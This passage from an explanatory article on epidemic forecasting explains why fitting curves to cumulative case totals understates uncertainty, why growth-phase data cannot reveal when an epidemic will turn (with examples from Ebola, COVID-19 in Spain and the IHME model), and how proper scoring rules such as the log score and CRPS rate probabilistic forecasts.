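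The fits to new cases recovered the true level of noise, but the fits to totals put it far too low, because a model can explain a smooth series with little noise. The totals also gave much narrower confidence intervals for $R_0$. These 99% intervals contained the true value only about 25% of the time. King and colleagues repeated the exercise with ordinary least squares, and again the intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have.

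The estimates of $R_0$ showed little bias with either kind of data, though individual estimates could be far from the true value. King and colleagues attribute the low bias to both series growing at the same rate early in an outbreak. The main harm in this experiment was therefore false confidence, which is still serious when comparing models because a modeller with such narrow intervals will reject good alternatives.

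They found the same pattern in weekly Ebola reports from West Africa up to 1 October 2014. They measured noise by a parameter $k$. For large counts, the typical reporting error is about $\sqrt{k}$ times the count. These are the estimates from the deterministic model, with 95% confidence intervals for $R_0$:

| Country | $k$, new cases | $k$, totals | $R_0$, new cases | $R_0$, totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
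| Guinea | 0.37 | 0.024 | 1.2 (1.2–1.3) | 1.2 (1.2–1.24) |
| Liberia | 0.23 | 0.02 | 1.9 (1.7–2.2) | 2.0 (1.9–2.1) |
| Sierra Leone | 0.04 | 0.0011 | 1.3 (1.3–1.4) | 1.3 (1.25–1.31) |

For Sierra Leone, the typical error falls from 20% of a weekly count to about 3% of a cumulative total. Part of this drop is real, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a sum, which makes a total more accurate, in proportion to its size, than a single week's count. The mistake is to treat the 3% as an independent error every week. King and colleagues point out that a model with independent errors around the total can, oddly, simulate totals that go down.

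King and colleagues also forecast the Sierra Leone outbreak in two ways. The deterministic model, fitted to cumulative totals, gave a narrow range that widened slowly. The stochastic model, fitted to weekly cases, gave a much wider range that grew with the forecast horizon, because chance events in transmission add up over time. The two forecasts differ in both model and data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using totals. King and colleagues also didn't score the forecasts against later cases, so the comparison covers only their width. The simulations are better evidence on totals, because there they fitted the same model to both kinds of data.

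Another advantage of fitting new cases was that it exposed a bad model. When King and colleagues simulated outbreaks from the fitted stochastic model, the results varied more from week to week than the real reports from Guinea and Liberia. They concluded that a simple SEIR model probably did not describe those outbreaks well. The model passed this check for Sierra Leone but did worse on stricter ones.

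They make four recommendations:

- Fit models to raw counts whenever possible, and "never to temporally accumulated data".
- When a model has to break an assumption such as independent errors, check what difference that makes.
- Avoid forecasts from deterministic models, which can't express uncertainty properly.
- Prefer stochastic models in most cases, and compare their simulations with the real data.

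King and colleagues argue that urgency no longer justifies the older methods, since their stochastic fits to the Ebola data took about 3.6 hours on a cluster of 100 processors. Their evidence strongly supports the first recommendation, never to fit models to cumulative counts, when a modeller needs confidence intervals. But their results on $R_0$ don't justify "never", because those estimates were about equally good with cumulative counts.

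### Can totals change the growth rate too?

Ma, Dushoff and colleagues ran a similar test with simpler curves in *Estimating Initial Epidemic Growth Rates* (2014). They simulated 1,000 epidemics in a population of one million, with a true growth rate of 0.12 per day. They fitted exponential, logistic and Richards curves (a Richards curve is a logistic curve with an extra parameter for how abruptly growth slows) and, for deaths, a logistic curve with a delay between infection and death.

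Most of these curves describe the total, $c(t)$. To fit them to new cases, Ma and colleagues subtracted each value from the next:

$$x(t) = c(t + \Delta t) - c(t).$$

A modeller who wants a logistic curve can therefore keep it and still compare it with new cases.

In simulations by Ma and colleagues, fitting cumulative rather than daily deaths made every curve's 95% intervals contain the true growth rate much less often. They attribute this to the strong correlations between totals, though they tested totals only on deaths. With daily deaths, and 2% of patients dying, the intervals contained the true rate 88% of the time for the Richards curve and 84% for the delayed logistic. With 2% of cases reported and data running to about the peak, the figures were close to 95% for the Richards curve and about 90% for the logistic. Both of these curves gave accurate growth rates with data up to the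 peak, but the exponential curve soon became inaccurate as growth slowed.

When the simulated authorities reported every case, the intervals for new cases were also too narrow, whichever curve Ma and colleagues used. With perfect reporting, the only randomness left is in transmission, which makes successive daily counts depend on each other even before anyone adds them up. Fitting new cases avoids only the dependence that comes from adding.

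In these simulations, fitting to totals mainly affected the uncertainty, but in a real outbreak it can also change the estimated growth rate. González-Parra, Vestrand and Mujynya (2025), in *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak*, fitted an exponential curve to weekly new cases and found a growth rate of about 0.66 per week. Fitting the same curve to the totals gave about 0.86. This shortened the doubling time from 7.4 days to 5.6 days and raised their estimate of $R_0$ from about 32 to about 40.

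González-Parra and colleagues expected the higher figure. They mention that later weeks dominate the squared error in cumulative fits, and they suggest that the growth rate is inflated because an exponential model leaves out recoveries, but it leaves them out in both fits, so this can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a total starts from a small base and at first grows faster than new cases do. Suppose an outbreak has 10 new cases every week. Its growth rate is zero, but its totals are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and an exponential curve fitted to them would have a positive growth rate.

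Their other results fit this explanation. $R_0$ was about 30 from either kind of data with an SIR model, which calculates the total by adding up its own new cases, and about 75 from either with an SEIR model. King and colleagues also used a model of this kind, so their reassuring result about bias may not apply to fitting an exponential curve directly to the totals.

### When running totals are useful

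Reports often arrive at irregular intervals, and a total is easy to use when some are missing. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, World Health Organization updates came every 2 to 9 days. Towers, Patterson-Lomba and Castillo-Chavez (2014), in *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number*, nevertheless managed without fitting totals. If cases grow at rate $\rho$, the number of new cases between reports at times $t_1$ and $t_2$ is proportional to

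$$e^{\rho t_2} - e^{\rho t_1},$$

however long the gap. They compared this with the difference between successive totals, using ten reports at a time. In Guinea and Liberia, growth seemed to speed up between mid-July and mid-August, a change that a single exponential curve through the whole record could not represent.

Towers and colleagues' comparison with earlier work also shows that fitting cumulative counts need not ruin an estimate. Two earlier analyses fitted models to cumulative Ebola cases, and their reproduction numbers for Guinea and Liberia fell within the confidence intervals of Towers and colleagues. The estimates for Sierra Leone were higher, but Towers and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that control measures worked from the start.

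Late reporting is a better argument for totals. The Zika study mentions delays, missing data and corrections to dates, and says totals smooth out some of this variation. Suppose a clinic reports Sunday's 30 cases on Monday. Sunday's count is 30 too low and Monday's is 30 too high, but the cumulative total is right by Monday. These two errors cancel, so they are not independent, and the $\sqrt{s/t}$ result does not apply to them. Weekly counts remove much of this problem without adding up the whole epidemic, and Ma and colleagues found that grouping daily cases by week hardly changed their growth rates. Totals also don't remove errors that nobody corrects, such as cases the clinic never reports.

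Sometimes planners need to know the total, for instance when deciding how many courses of treatment to buy. In *Forecasting the final disease size*, Brunner and Kühleitner used monthly totals from the West African Ebola epidemic, which ended with 28,616 cases. With at least 16 months of data, their forecasts of the final size were within 8% using ordinary least squares and within 6% using the weighted version. These forecasts were good, but the epidemic had peaked at about month 10, so they are little evidence of how well either method works during the growth phase. Ordinary least squares also underestimated the final size every time, which is more dangerous for planning than overestimating it.

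*Nowcasting COVID‐19 incidence indicators during the Italian first outbreak* uses a sound method to calculate probabilities for totals, modelling each total given the one before it. The previous total is already known, so only the new cases are uncertain, and the calculation is the same as for daily counts. The method assumes that daily counts vary independently around their average curve, so it doesn't account for the dependence between them that contagion creates.

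### Do recent papers correct for the problem?

Some authors know about the problem and avoid it. *Mid-Epidemic Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (2020), on the UK, says that new cases may be preferable to totals, whose related errors lead modellers to understate uncertainty. *Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China*, from the same year, still fitted three growth models to cumulative counts by least squares, with only 15 to 19 days of data.

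In *A two-parameter, minimal-data model to predict dengue cases*, Hosseini, Cohnstaedt and Scoglio (2025) forecast cumulative totals and scored their forecasts on those totals. They fitted a logistic curve to dengue outbreaks in Florida, forecast the next four weeks each week, and reported an RMSE of 5.7 cases over 258 forecasts. In the largest outbreak, the total rose from 19 to 165 in 13 weeks, or about 11 new cases a week. The RMSE one week ahead was 5.0, which is about 3% of the final total but nearly half of an average week's new cases.

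A forecast made one week ahead has the same error for the cumulative total as for new cases, because the last total is already known. The RMSE of 5.0 is therefore valid, but comparing it with the wrong quantity can be misleading.

The probabilities in the Florida study have a different problem, which is that they are too spread out. Hosseini and colleagues treat the next total as a Poisson count and rule out values below the last reported total. A Poisson count that averages 165 has a standard deviation of about 13. But if 154 of those cases are already on record and about 11 are new, the standard deviation of the new cases is only about 3. Ruling out impossible values narrows the forecast somewhat, but not enough. Ignoring the dependence between totals therefore doesn't always cause overconfidence, and can make a one-week forecast underconfident.

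Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, studied an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Confirmed cases rose from 8 on 14 May 2026 to 2,073 on 14 July. They fitted four curves to 21 cumulative counts by least squares and compared them by RMSE and two related criteria:

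| Curve | RMSE | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 128.0 | No limit |
| Logistic | 55.9 | 2,435 |
| Gompertz | 34.1 | 3,512 |
| Richards | 34.4 | 3,486 |

Mwenebitu and colleagues ranked the Gompertz curve first, but they had limited the Richards curve's extra parameter to values they considered biologically plausible. Without that limit, the Richards curve had the lowest RMSE, 18.9, but its final outbreak size rose above 24,000, about seven times that of the Gompertz curve. They conclude, rightly, that the data could not determine the final size.

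They acknowledge that their totals are serially correlated and that the ranking reflects only the data used for fitting, but their 95% ranges do not correct for the correlation. To produce those ranges, they shuffled each curve's errors at random, added them back to the curve and refitted it, 2,000 times. Shuffling breaks up the long runs of errors above or below the curve that are typical of totals. A better method would simulate new cases, add them up and then fit the curve, so that the simulated totals also had correlated errors.

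The forecast ranges for total cases by January 2027 were 2,182 to 2,722 with the logistic curve and 3,049 to 4,110 with the Gompertz curve. The ranges don't overlap, so at least one had to be wrong. Cases were rising by about 48 a day in early July, and at that pace the total would pass the top of the logistic range in two weeks.

Mwenebitu and colleagues had practical reasons for using totals. Eight of the 61 situation reports were missing, and officials sometimes revised the figures, so the difference between two totals was not always a count of new cases. But they could still have fitted the 20 differences between the 21 totals they used, because those totals never fell and the method of Towers and colleagues can handle uneven gaps. A batch of reclassified cases would have caused a spike in only one interval, whereas it raises every later total.

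They also tested the Gompertz curve by fitting it to earlier data and forecasting the total for 14 July. With data up to reports 39, 44, 50 and 55, the forecasts were 27.0%, 21.9%, 12.2% and 5.6% too low. The last of these seems quite accurate. But most of the 2,073 cases were already on record when each forecast began, and the errors look different as a share of the cases still to come:

| Data up to report | Cases by then | Cases still to come | Shortfall, share of total | Shortfall, share of cases to come |
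|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1,274 | 799 | 21.9% | 57% |
| 50 | 1,528 | 545 | 12.2% | 46% |
| 55 | 1,792 | 281 | 5.6% | 41% |

Even six days ahead, the forecast missed about two fifths of the increase. Part of that error was already present when the forecast began, because the fitted curve does not have to pass through the latest total. Some of the increase may also have come from revisions to the counts.

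## Can data from the growth phase show when an epidemic will turn?

Data from the growth phase usually can't show when an epidemic will turn. Counts of new cases show a turn sooner than running totals do, but only once it has begun. Before that, curves that turn soon, turn late or never turn can all fit the same counts closely, so RMSE does little to distinguish them.

### Curves that share a start

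Long before its turning point $t_0$, the logistic curve $C(t) = K/(1+e^{-r(t-t_0)})$ is almost equal to

$$Ke^{-rt_0}\,e^{rt},$$

which is an exponential curve. If this exponential continues, it exceeds the logistic curve by the factor

$$1 + e^{r(t-t_0)}.$$

With $r = 0.2$ per day, the exponential curve is 5% higher than the logistic curve fifteen days before the turning point, twice as high at the turning point, and 21 times as high fifteen days after it.

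The early formula contains the final size $K$ and the date $t_0$ only in the combination $Ke^{-rt_0}$. A modeller can therefore double the final size, move the turning point $\ln 2/r$ or 3.5 days later, and get almost the same early curve. A final size ten times larger needs a delay of only 11.5 days. Here are cumulative counts for three such curves:

| Day | Logistic, final size 10,000, turns on day 40 | Logistic, final size 100,000, turns on day 51.5 | Exponential, never turns |
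|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 183 | 183 |
| 25 | 474 | 495 | 498 |
| 30 | 1,192 | 1,335 | 1,353 |
| 40 | 5,000 | 9,091 | 10,000 |
| 55 | 9,526 | 66,761 | 200,855 |

New cases separate the curves somewhat better, because the factor for incidence is the square of the factor above. On day 25 the smaller logistic curve has about 90 new cases a day and the exponential about 100. But chance alone can easily hide a gap of that size, and reporting adds more error. Fitting the exponential to the data can also lower its growth rate slightly, which closes much of the gap.

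In a large epidemic with accurate reports, the slowdown would stand out earlier. At 10,000 new cases a day, chance variation in the daily count is only about 1%. Even then, the modeller has to know what kind of slowdown to look for.

### The shape of the slowdown is unknown too

A logistic curve has three unknown parameters, so three exact counts would determine it completely. The researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that this misses the main difficulty, which is that nobody knows whether the epidemic follows a logistic curve. He considers a wider family,

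$$\frac{dC}{dt} = rC\,\bigl(1 - H(C/K)\bigr),$$

where $H$ is a slowing term that is close to 0 at the start and reaches 1 at the end. The logistic curve has $H(x) = x$. This would be right if people met one another at random and never changed their behaviour, but they have different numbers of friends, their friends know each other, and they stay at home when they are frightened.

Armstrong tried four slowing terms: $x$, $x^2$, $\sqrt{x}$, and one that is zero until the outbreak reaches half its final size. He gave the curves the same starting value and initial slope, but they later diverged widely. They still differed when he also gave them the same final size.

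In that last case, suppose the total number of cases starts at 10, initially grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and ends at 10,000.

| Slowing term $H(x)$ | Turning point | New cases per day at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ (logistic) | Day 34.5 | 500 |
| $x^2$ | Day 33 | 770 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | Day 40 | 306 |
| 0 up to $x = 1/2$, then $2x - 1$ | Day 31 | 1,000 |

On day 15 the four totals lie between 177 and 201, but the peaks differ by more than a factor of three, even with the final size already known. That difference matters a great deal to a hospital.

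The turn is hardest to predict in the last curve, where new cases grow exponentially until the day they start to fall. Even perfect counts from before day 31 give no sign of it. Something similar can happen when a government closes schools and workplaces on a particular date. As Armstrong points out, if the early and late slowdowns have different causes, early data contain no information about the late one.

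### How long does one have to wait?

*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much chance alone would limit what a modeller could learn, even if the form of the model were known. In the paper's version of the SIR model, infections and recoveries happen at random times, and the modeller sees every one of them. The disease spreads in an effective population of $N$, which is the real population multiplied by the share of infections that get reported. That share is usually unknown, so $N$ is too, and both the peak height and the final size are proportional to $N$.

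After $m$ recorded events, the average squared error of any unbiased estimate of $N$, as a fraction of $N^2$, is at least of the order of

$$\frac{N^2}{m^3}.$$

The estimate is therefore useless until $m$ reaches roughly $N^{2/3}$. For an effective population of a million, that is 10,000 events, or 1% of $N$. But exponential growth takes two thirds as long to get from 1 to 10,000 as from 1 to a million, because it multiplies by ten four times instead of six. Baek and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the final number of infections until about two thirds of the time to the epidemic's peak has passed.

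The rates of transmission and recovery are much easier to estimate. Their squared errors shrink roughly in proportion to $1/m$, however large the population is. So early data can give a good estimate of how fast an epidemic is growing but very little information about how large it will become.

Two thirds is a minimum. The result ignores constant factors, applies to large populations, and assumes perfect records and behaviour that never changes. In practice the wait has often been longer. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted extended Richards curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, and could detect its three turning points only 5 to 10 days after they happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that the estimate of the final size became stable once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

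### Spain in March 2020

A slowdown need not lead to a peak at all, as Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, show with an SIR model that includes confinement. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate $q$ and leave it at a rate $p$, because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which active cases recover or die, so that $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$. While few people have been infected, confinement brings the growth rate of active cases down from $\beta - \gamma$ towards

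$$\beta\,\frac{p}{p+q} - \gamma.$$

This is negative only if

$$R_0\,\frac{p}{p+q} < 1.$$

On the other side of this threshold, confinement slows the epidemic but doesn't stop it, and cases keep growing until enough people are immune. The curve bends in both situations, so the bend doesn't prove that the measures will succeed.

The two sides of the threshold can look remarkably alike. For Spain, the median estimates of Castro and colleagues were $\beta = 0.425$, $\gamma = 0.021$, $q = 0.062$ and $p = 0.007$ per day. With these values, growth slows from a doubling every 1.7 days to a doubling every 31 days, and confinement never reverses it. If $p$ were 0.003 instead, active cases would peak 87 days after confinement began. But 18 days into confinement, the two versions would differ by only 6% in active cases, with doubling times of 5.2 and 5.6 days. (The implied $R_0$ of about 20 is not a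 realistic measure of how contagious the virus was. It reflects how long the official records counted a patient as active, and Castro and colleagues warn that such fitted parameters need not match direct measurements.)

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's active cases from 1 to 29 March 2020. Schools there closed on 11 March, and a strict lockdown followed on 14 March. They used logarithms to avoid giving later dates extra weight. The curve followed the data well, but the epidemic flattened at one edge of the curve's 95% range and grew exponentially at the other. Under the model, the probability that confinement would produce any peak was only 26%.

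Active cases did peak, around 18 April, but this doesn't show that the 26% probability was wrong. Events with that probability happen about one time in four. The peak also came under a stricter lockdown than the one the forecast assumed, because Spain closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks on 30 March, the day after the last count in the fit. Castro and colleagues suggest that this tightening may have been important in stopping the spread. That is plausible, but their forecast can't establish it, because cases could have peaked without the tightening.

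The date also needs some care. Active cases peak later than incidence, so the turning point in new cases came before 18 April.

To test whether poor data were the problem, Castro and colleagues generated noiseless data from the model's own equations, using the Spanish median values. In this artificial epidemic, confinement fails to stop the spread. A fit to the growth phase still allowed a wide range of possible futures and gave confinement a 3% chance of success. They conclude that the difficulty is not due to wrong or incomplete data.

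The test does not support so strong a conclusion. The probability of a peak was 26% with real counts and 3% with perfect ones, which suggests that cleaner data would have helped a lot with this question. The fitting method also allowed for random errors that the artificial data did not contain, which probably explains some of the remaining spread. Baek and colleagues show that, for the plain SIR model, noiseless data over any period, however short, would determine every parameter. But health ministries never have noiseless data, so the warning still applies in practice.

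The rest of the epidemic was still hard to predict after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the model's estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 covered about three months, centred on the end of October. By July, new cases in Spain had settled on a long plateau. Logistic and Gompertz curves can't represent such a plateau, or an epidemic that slows down without stopping. Someone who compares only curves of this kind has assumed, before looking at any data, that the epidemic will turn.

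### Equally good fits, different epidemics

Even a complete outbreak may not determine a model's parameters. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, fitted the SIR model by least squares to the Omicron wave in New York City, from 28 November 2021 to 20 February 2022. They fixed the average infectious period at one value after another and let the computer find the best values for everything else. Two of their fits are almost the same curve:

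| Infectious period | $R_0$ | Error relative to the data | Early growth per day | Final decline per day | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 days | 1.5 | 6.4% | 0.174 | 0.130 | 59% |
| 25.6 days | 5.5 | 5.9% | 0.175 | 0.038 | 99.6% |

The relative error here is RMSE divided by the root mean square of the counts, so it ranks the fits as RMSE would. The fit with the lowest error has an infectious period of 25.6 days, which is far too long for most people with COVID-19. The results for London were similar, with an error of 12.7% for a period of 1.9 days and 11.7% for a period of 29.1 days. Shayak and colleagues left two weeks around Christmas and New Year out of the London data because reporting seemed unreliable then.

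Why are the curves so alike? In an SIR model with infectious period $\tau$, the early growth rate is

$$\frac{R_0 - 1}{\tau}.$$

The growth phase provides only one number, the growth rate, from which to estimate both $R_0$ and the infectious period, so a longer infectious period can be matched by a larger $R_0$. Shayak and colleagues prove that perfect data could separate the two, because the rate of decline at the very end of the outbreak supplies a second number. The fits do differ there, but a forecaster in the growth phase doesn't have those data yet. Shayak and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that incidence from before the peak is not enough to estimate $R_0$ reliably.

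This ambiguity affects a forecast only when something changes, because until then two curves that coincide give the same prediction, whatever their parameters. After the New York wave, 41% of people would still be susceptible according to one fit and almost nobody according to the other, so the two fits have very different implications for another wave.

Fernández-Villaverde and Jones (2020), in *Estimating and Simulating a SIRD Model of COVID-19*, had the same problem with data on deaths. Their model fitted the data equally well whether the virus killed 0.3% or 1.0% of the people it infected. For a given number of deaths, the lower rate means more than three times as many past infections, and so more immunity. They note that the true rate greatly affects how far a place can relax social distancing without a new rise in deaths.

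### A model with the turn built in

The projections shown beside the White House's "cubic fit" came from a model in which deaths had to peak. IHME launched it on 26 March 2020 to help hospitals prepare. Aravkin (2020), who worked at the institute, explains that the model represented cumulative deaths in each place as the running total of a bell curve, so daily deaths rose and then fell symmetrically. Three parameters for each place set the level of deaths, the date of the peak and the pace of the rise and fall. The modellers estimated all the places together and let the peak date depend on social distancing.

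On a bell curve, daily deaths are proportional to $e^{-(t-t_0)^2/2w^2}$, where $w$ sets the width. Their growth rate is

$$\frac{t_0 - t}{w^2},$$

which falls by the same amount every day. If the growth rate is 0.2 today and drops by 0.01 a day, the peak is 20 days away. If it drops by only 0.005 a day, the peak is 40 days away. The forecast thus depends on how quickly growth is slowing, which early counts measure badly. IHME could produce precise-looking dates because it borrowed the shape from places further into their epidemics. According to KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*, these were at first Wuhan and later also 19 cities in Italy and Spain.

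*Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, April 2020) is the best-known criticism of the model. It called the model a statistical one "with no epidemiologic basis" and compared it to Farr's law, an old method that shifts and scales a bell curve to fit an epidemic. It argued that many bell curves fit the early data but differ in how long the epidemic lasts and how many people die. The model also assumed that distancing had the same effect everywhere, although China had imposed stricter rules than most places after only 17 deaths. A review from Johns Hopkins University, NCRC's *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, added that the approach had limited ability to capture slow declines and resurgences.

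IHME's projections were unstable. On 27 March it projected 10,243 deaths in New York State by early August, with a range of 5,167 to 26,444. Three days later the figure was 15,546, and on 3 April it was 16,262. Theo Vos of IHME replied that such changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted" (KQED), which was true at the time. But on 4 May IHME projected 32,132 deaths for New York, with a range of 29,248 to 37,136, which did not overlap with the range from 27 March.

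Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure*, measured how often New York's daily deaths fell inside the model's 95% prediction intervals, for forecasts from 1 to 14 days ahead:

| Forecasts made | Version of the model | Daily deaths inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 31 March | Original | 54.3% |
| 3 April to 3 May | Revised, with wider intervals | 74.0% |
| From 4 May | Revised again | 52.6% |

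Coverage was far below 95% in every version. The improvement in April is less impressive than it looks, because the intervals were then so wide, from around 300 to 2,000 deaths a day.

The bell curve doesn't explain all of this. Chin and colleagues examined three other models, and only 10.2% of all the predictions came within 10% of the deaths recorded in the data behind each model. The records were also erratic, and one widely used source showed a negative number of deaths for 19 April. IHME's forecasts of intensive-care beds are clearer evidence that its model handled the turn badly. They were much too high in late March and too low from the third week of April. A symmetrical curve that has risen steeply also has to fall steeply, and in late April the model predicted that New York would need no intensive-care beds by mid-May.

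IHME's modellers noticed this too. Aravkin writes that some peaks were wider than a bell curve and some trajectories were asymmetric, so they began to combine several staggered bell curves. They also replaced their formula for uncertainty with one based on the model's past errors on data not used to fit it. In late April the institute raised its projections, explaining that many states had "flatter and thus longer epidemic peaks" and that deaths were not falling very quickly afterwards (GeekWire). Christopher Murray, its director, conceded on television that "all models are flawed", but said his was the closest to accurate (Fox News' *Dr. Murray addresses concerns over COVID-19 models being used to guide policy*).

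Schroeder (2021), a philosopher who has co-written work with Murray, offers a better defence in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, arguing that the model projected what would happen under strict distancing and wasn't really a forecast. Its web page was headed "projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and it assumed that every state would soon impose strict measures and keep them. The United States didn't do so. In early April the model projected about 60,000 deaths, and the country had 107,000 by the end of May, but the difference can't refute a projection of what would have happened under different policies.

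This is a convincing reply to people who judged the model by its national total, though Schroeder admits that Murray himself spoke of making a forecast. But it doesn't excuse the poor coverage. Deaths lag infections by about two weeks, so changes in distancing made after a forecast could hardly have affected deaths in the next 14 days.

On 4 May IHME combined the curve with a transmission model, so its forecasts could include a resurgence. The new version took account of mobility, population density, testing and temperature, and the national projection through early August rose to 134,475 deaths (IHME, 2020). But coverage in New York fell back to 52.6%, so adding a mechanism did not by itself make the stated uncertainty accurate.

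### What outside information can add

No way of scoring a fit can recover information that the counts don't contain. If two curves stay within a few per cent of each other on every observed date, they will get similar scores whether the fit is measured in cases, in logarithms or by likelihood, and noise may determine which scores better. Penalties for extra parameters can make the problem worse. The exponential curve has two parameters and the logistic has three, so before the turn a penalty tends to favour the exponential, which never turns. Later counts will eventually distinguish the two, but perhaps too late for the decision that depended on the forecast.

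A modeller can use evidence from other sources. Baek and colleagues found that the effective population was the only parameter that was hard to learn, and that an informed guess about it could overcome their limit. They used this approach to build one of the first county-level COVID-19 forecasts in the United States.

Antibody surveys are one source of such a guess, because they estimate how many people have been infected, including those who were never tested. They can also help to choose between fatality rates of 0.3% and 1.0%. If $R_0$ is 3, immunity alone stops the growth in the SIR model when two thirds of people have been infected. If a survey finds that 5% have been infected, that number still has to double almost four times, so any earlier turn must have another cause.

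The season can cause an epidemic to turn. In Brazil, mosquitoes become scarce from May each year, and *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* uses this to argue that the Zika epidemic of 2015–16 would probably turn before May 2016. Fixing a plausible date for the turn also made the estimate of the final size more stable. However, Drake (2005), in *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics*, describes research on meningitis in which a seasonal wind, the Harmattan, predicted the timing of epidemics well but not their size.

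Policy is harder to use, because forecasters may not know what a government will do. They can still publish a projection for each option, which Schroeder argues is what a policymaker choosing between them needs. A hospital manager ordering ventilators needs a forecast of what will happen, which includes a guess about the policy. Once a policy is in force, mobility data can show whether people are following it. Castro and colleagues suggest using phone locations to estimate $p$, the rate at which people leave confinement. In their model, a small change in $p$ can determine whether the epidemic peaks.

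A new variant can turn a decline into growth. Suppose an old variant causes 1,000 cases a day and is declining at a rate of 0.05 per day, while a new one causes 10 cases a day and is growing at 0.15. Total incidence will fall for another 17 days and then start to rise. A curve fitted to the total during those days would probably show a continuing decline and could have a very low RMSE. A laboratory that counts the variants separately could see the new one growing long before the total turns.

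## How do forecasters score a range of outcomes instead of one curve?

When the early data fit several possible futures, a forecaster can give each of them a probability instead of choosing one curve. RMSE doesn't use those probabilities, because it compares one predicted number with one outcome. Forecasters therefore use scores that account for the whole range.

### What a score for one number rewards

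A forecaster who thinks many outcomes are possible still has to report one number before anyone can compute an RMSE, and the best number depends on the score. Let $Y$ be next week's unknown count and $x$ the reported number. The expected squared error is

$$E\left[(x-Y)^2\right] = \text{Var}(Y) + (x - E[Y])^2,$$

which is smallest when $x$ is the mean. With absolute error, raising $x$ by one case adds one to the error if the outcome is lower and removes one if it is higher. The best $x$ is then the median, which has equal chances on either side.

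The mean and median of a forecast can be far apart in a growing epidemic, because a count can be several times higher than expected but never below zero. Suppose a forecaster's belief about the count is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. If the median is 1,000 and the logarithm has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1, the mean is $e^{\sigma^2/2} \approx 1.65$ times the median, or about 1,649.

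| Reported number | Expected absolute error | Square root of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the median) | 1,126 | 2,256 |
| 1,649 (the mean) | 1,263 | 2,161 |

The same forecaster, with the same belief, should report 1,649 if scored by RMSE, 1,000 if scored by mean absolute error, and only 368 if scored by average percentage error. The last number is lowest because only an overestimate can be wrong by more than 100% of the outcome.

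A score can rank the worse forecaster first if it doesn't suit the kind of number being reported, such as a mean or a median. Bosse (2025) simulated 1,000 skewed outcomes in *Scoring rules in scoringutils*, the guide to a software package for scoring forecasts. One forecaster always reported the mean of the outcomes, and the other reported a number about 10 lower, with random noise added. The noisy forecasts had a lower mean absolute error (32.5 against 34.5) because they were closer to the median, but the first forecaster had the lower squared error.

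### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome. Here the forecast is a set of probabilities, and lower scores are better. If the outcomes follow a distribution $G$, no forecast has a better expected score than $G$ under a *proper* scoring rule, and every other forecast has a worse one under a *strictly proper* rule. Forecasters who believe $G$ therefore can't expect to improve their score by reporting something else.

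*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two qualities of a good forecast. It should be calibrated, so that events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, and sharp, meaning that its range is narrow. Proper scores combine calibration and sharpness.

Improper scores are easy to invent. Until its 2018/19 edition, FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting challenge, used a score that also gave credit for probability placed near the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that three neighbouring levels of influenza have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, and the score counts adjacent levels as correct. An honest forecast gets credit for only 70% if the first or third level occurs, while claiming certainty about the middle level gets full credit whichever of the three occurs. The score therefore rewards false certainty, although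 Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, acknowledge that such a tolerance makes it easier for practitioners to interpret.

The *log score* is proper:

$$-\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome $y$. It ignores how the forecast divided the remaining probability. If $p_y$ is zero the score is infinite, so FluSight capped the penalty at 10, which made this score improper too.

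The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) also takes distance into account:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{y} F(x)^2\,dx \;+\; \int_{y}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - F(x)\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the count will be at most $x$. Once the outcome is known, the correct value of $F(x)$ is 1 for every $x$ at or above the outcome and 0 for every $x$ below it. The CRPS adds up the squared differences between $F(x)$ and these correct values. If a forecast names a single number with certainty, its CRPS equals the absolute error.

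The log score and the CRPS can rank forecasts differently when a forecast misses badly. In an example by Bracher and colleagues, forecast A has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, forecast B has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the outcome is 190. A has the better (lower) log score, 9.37 to 9.69, because its wider spread makes 190 slightly more probable. B has the better score on a close approximation to the CRPS, 87.8 to 103.9, because its range is nearer to 190.

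There are reasonable arguments for both rankings, and the choice depends on how much harm a rare, very bad forecast would do. If the count is hospital beds and a manager prepares for the 95% quantile (the number that demand should exceed only 5% of the time), they would prepare 118 beds using A and 128 using B. Bracher and colleagues therefore consider B the better forecast. But Bosse and colleagues suggest the log score for hospital capacity, because it penalises overconfidence much more heavily and a planner may prefer too much caution to too little.

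### Working out an interval score by hand

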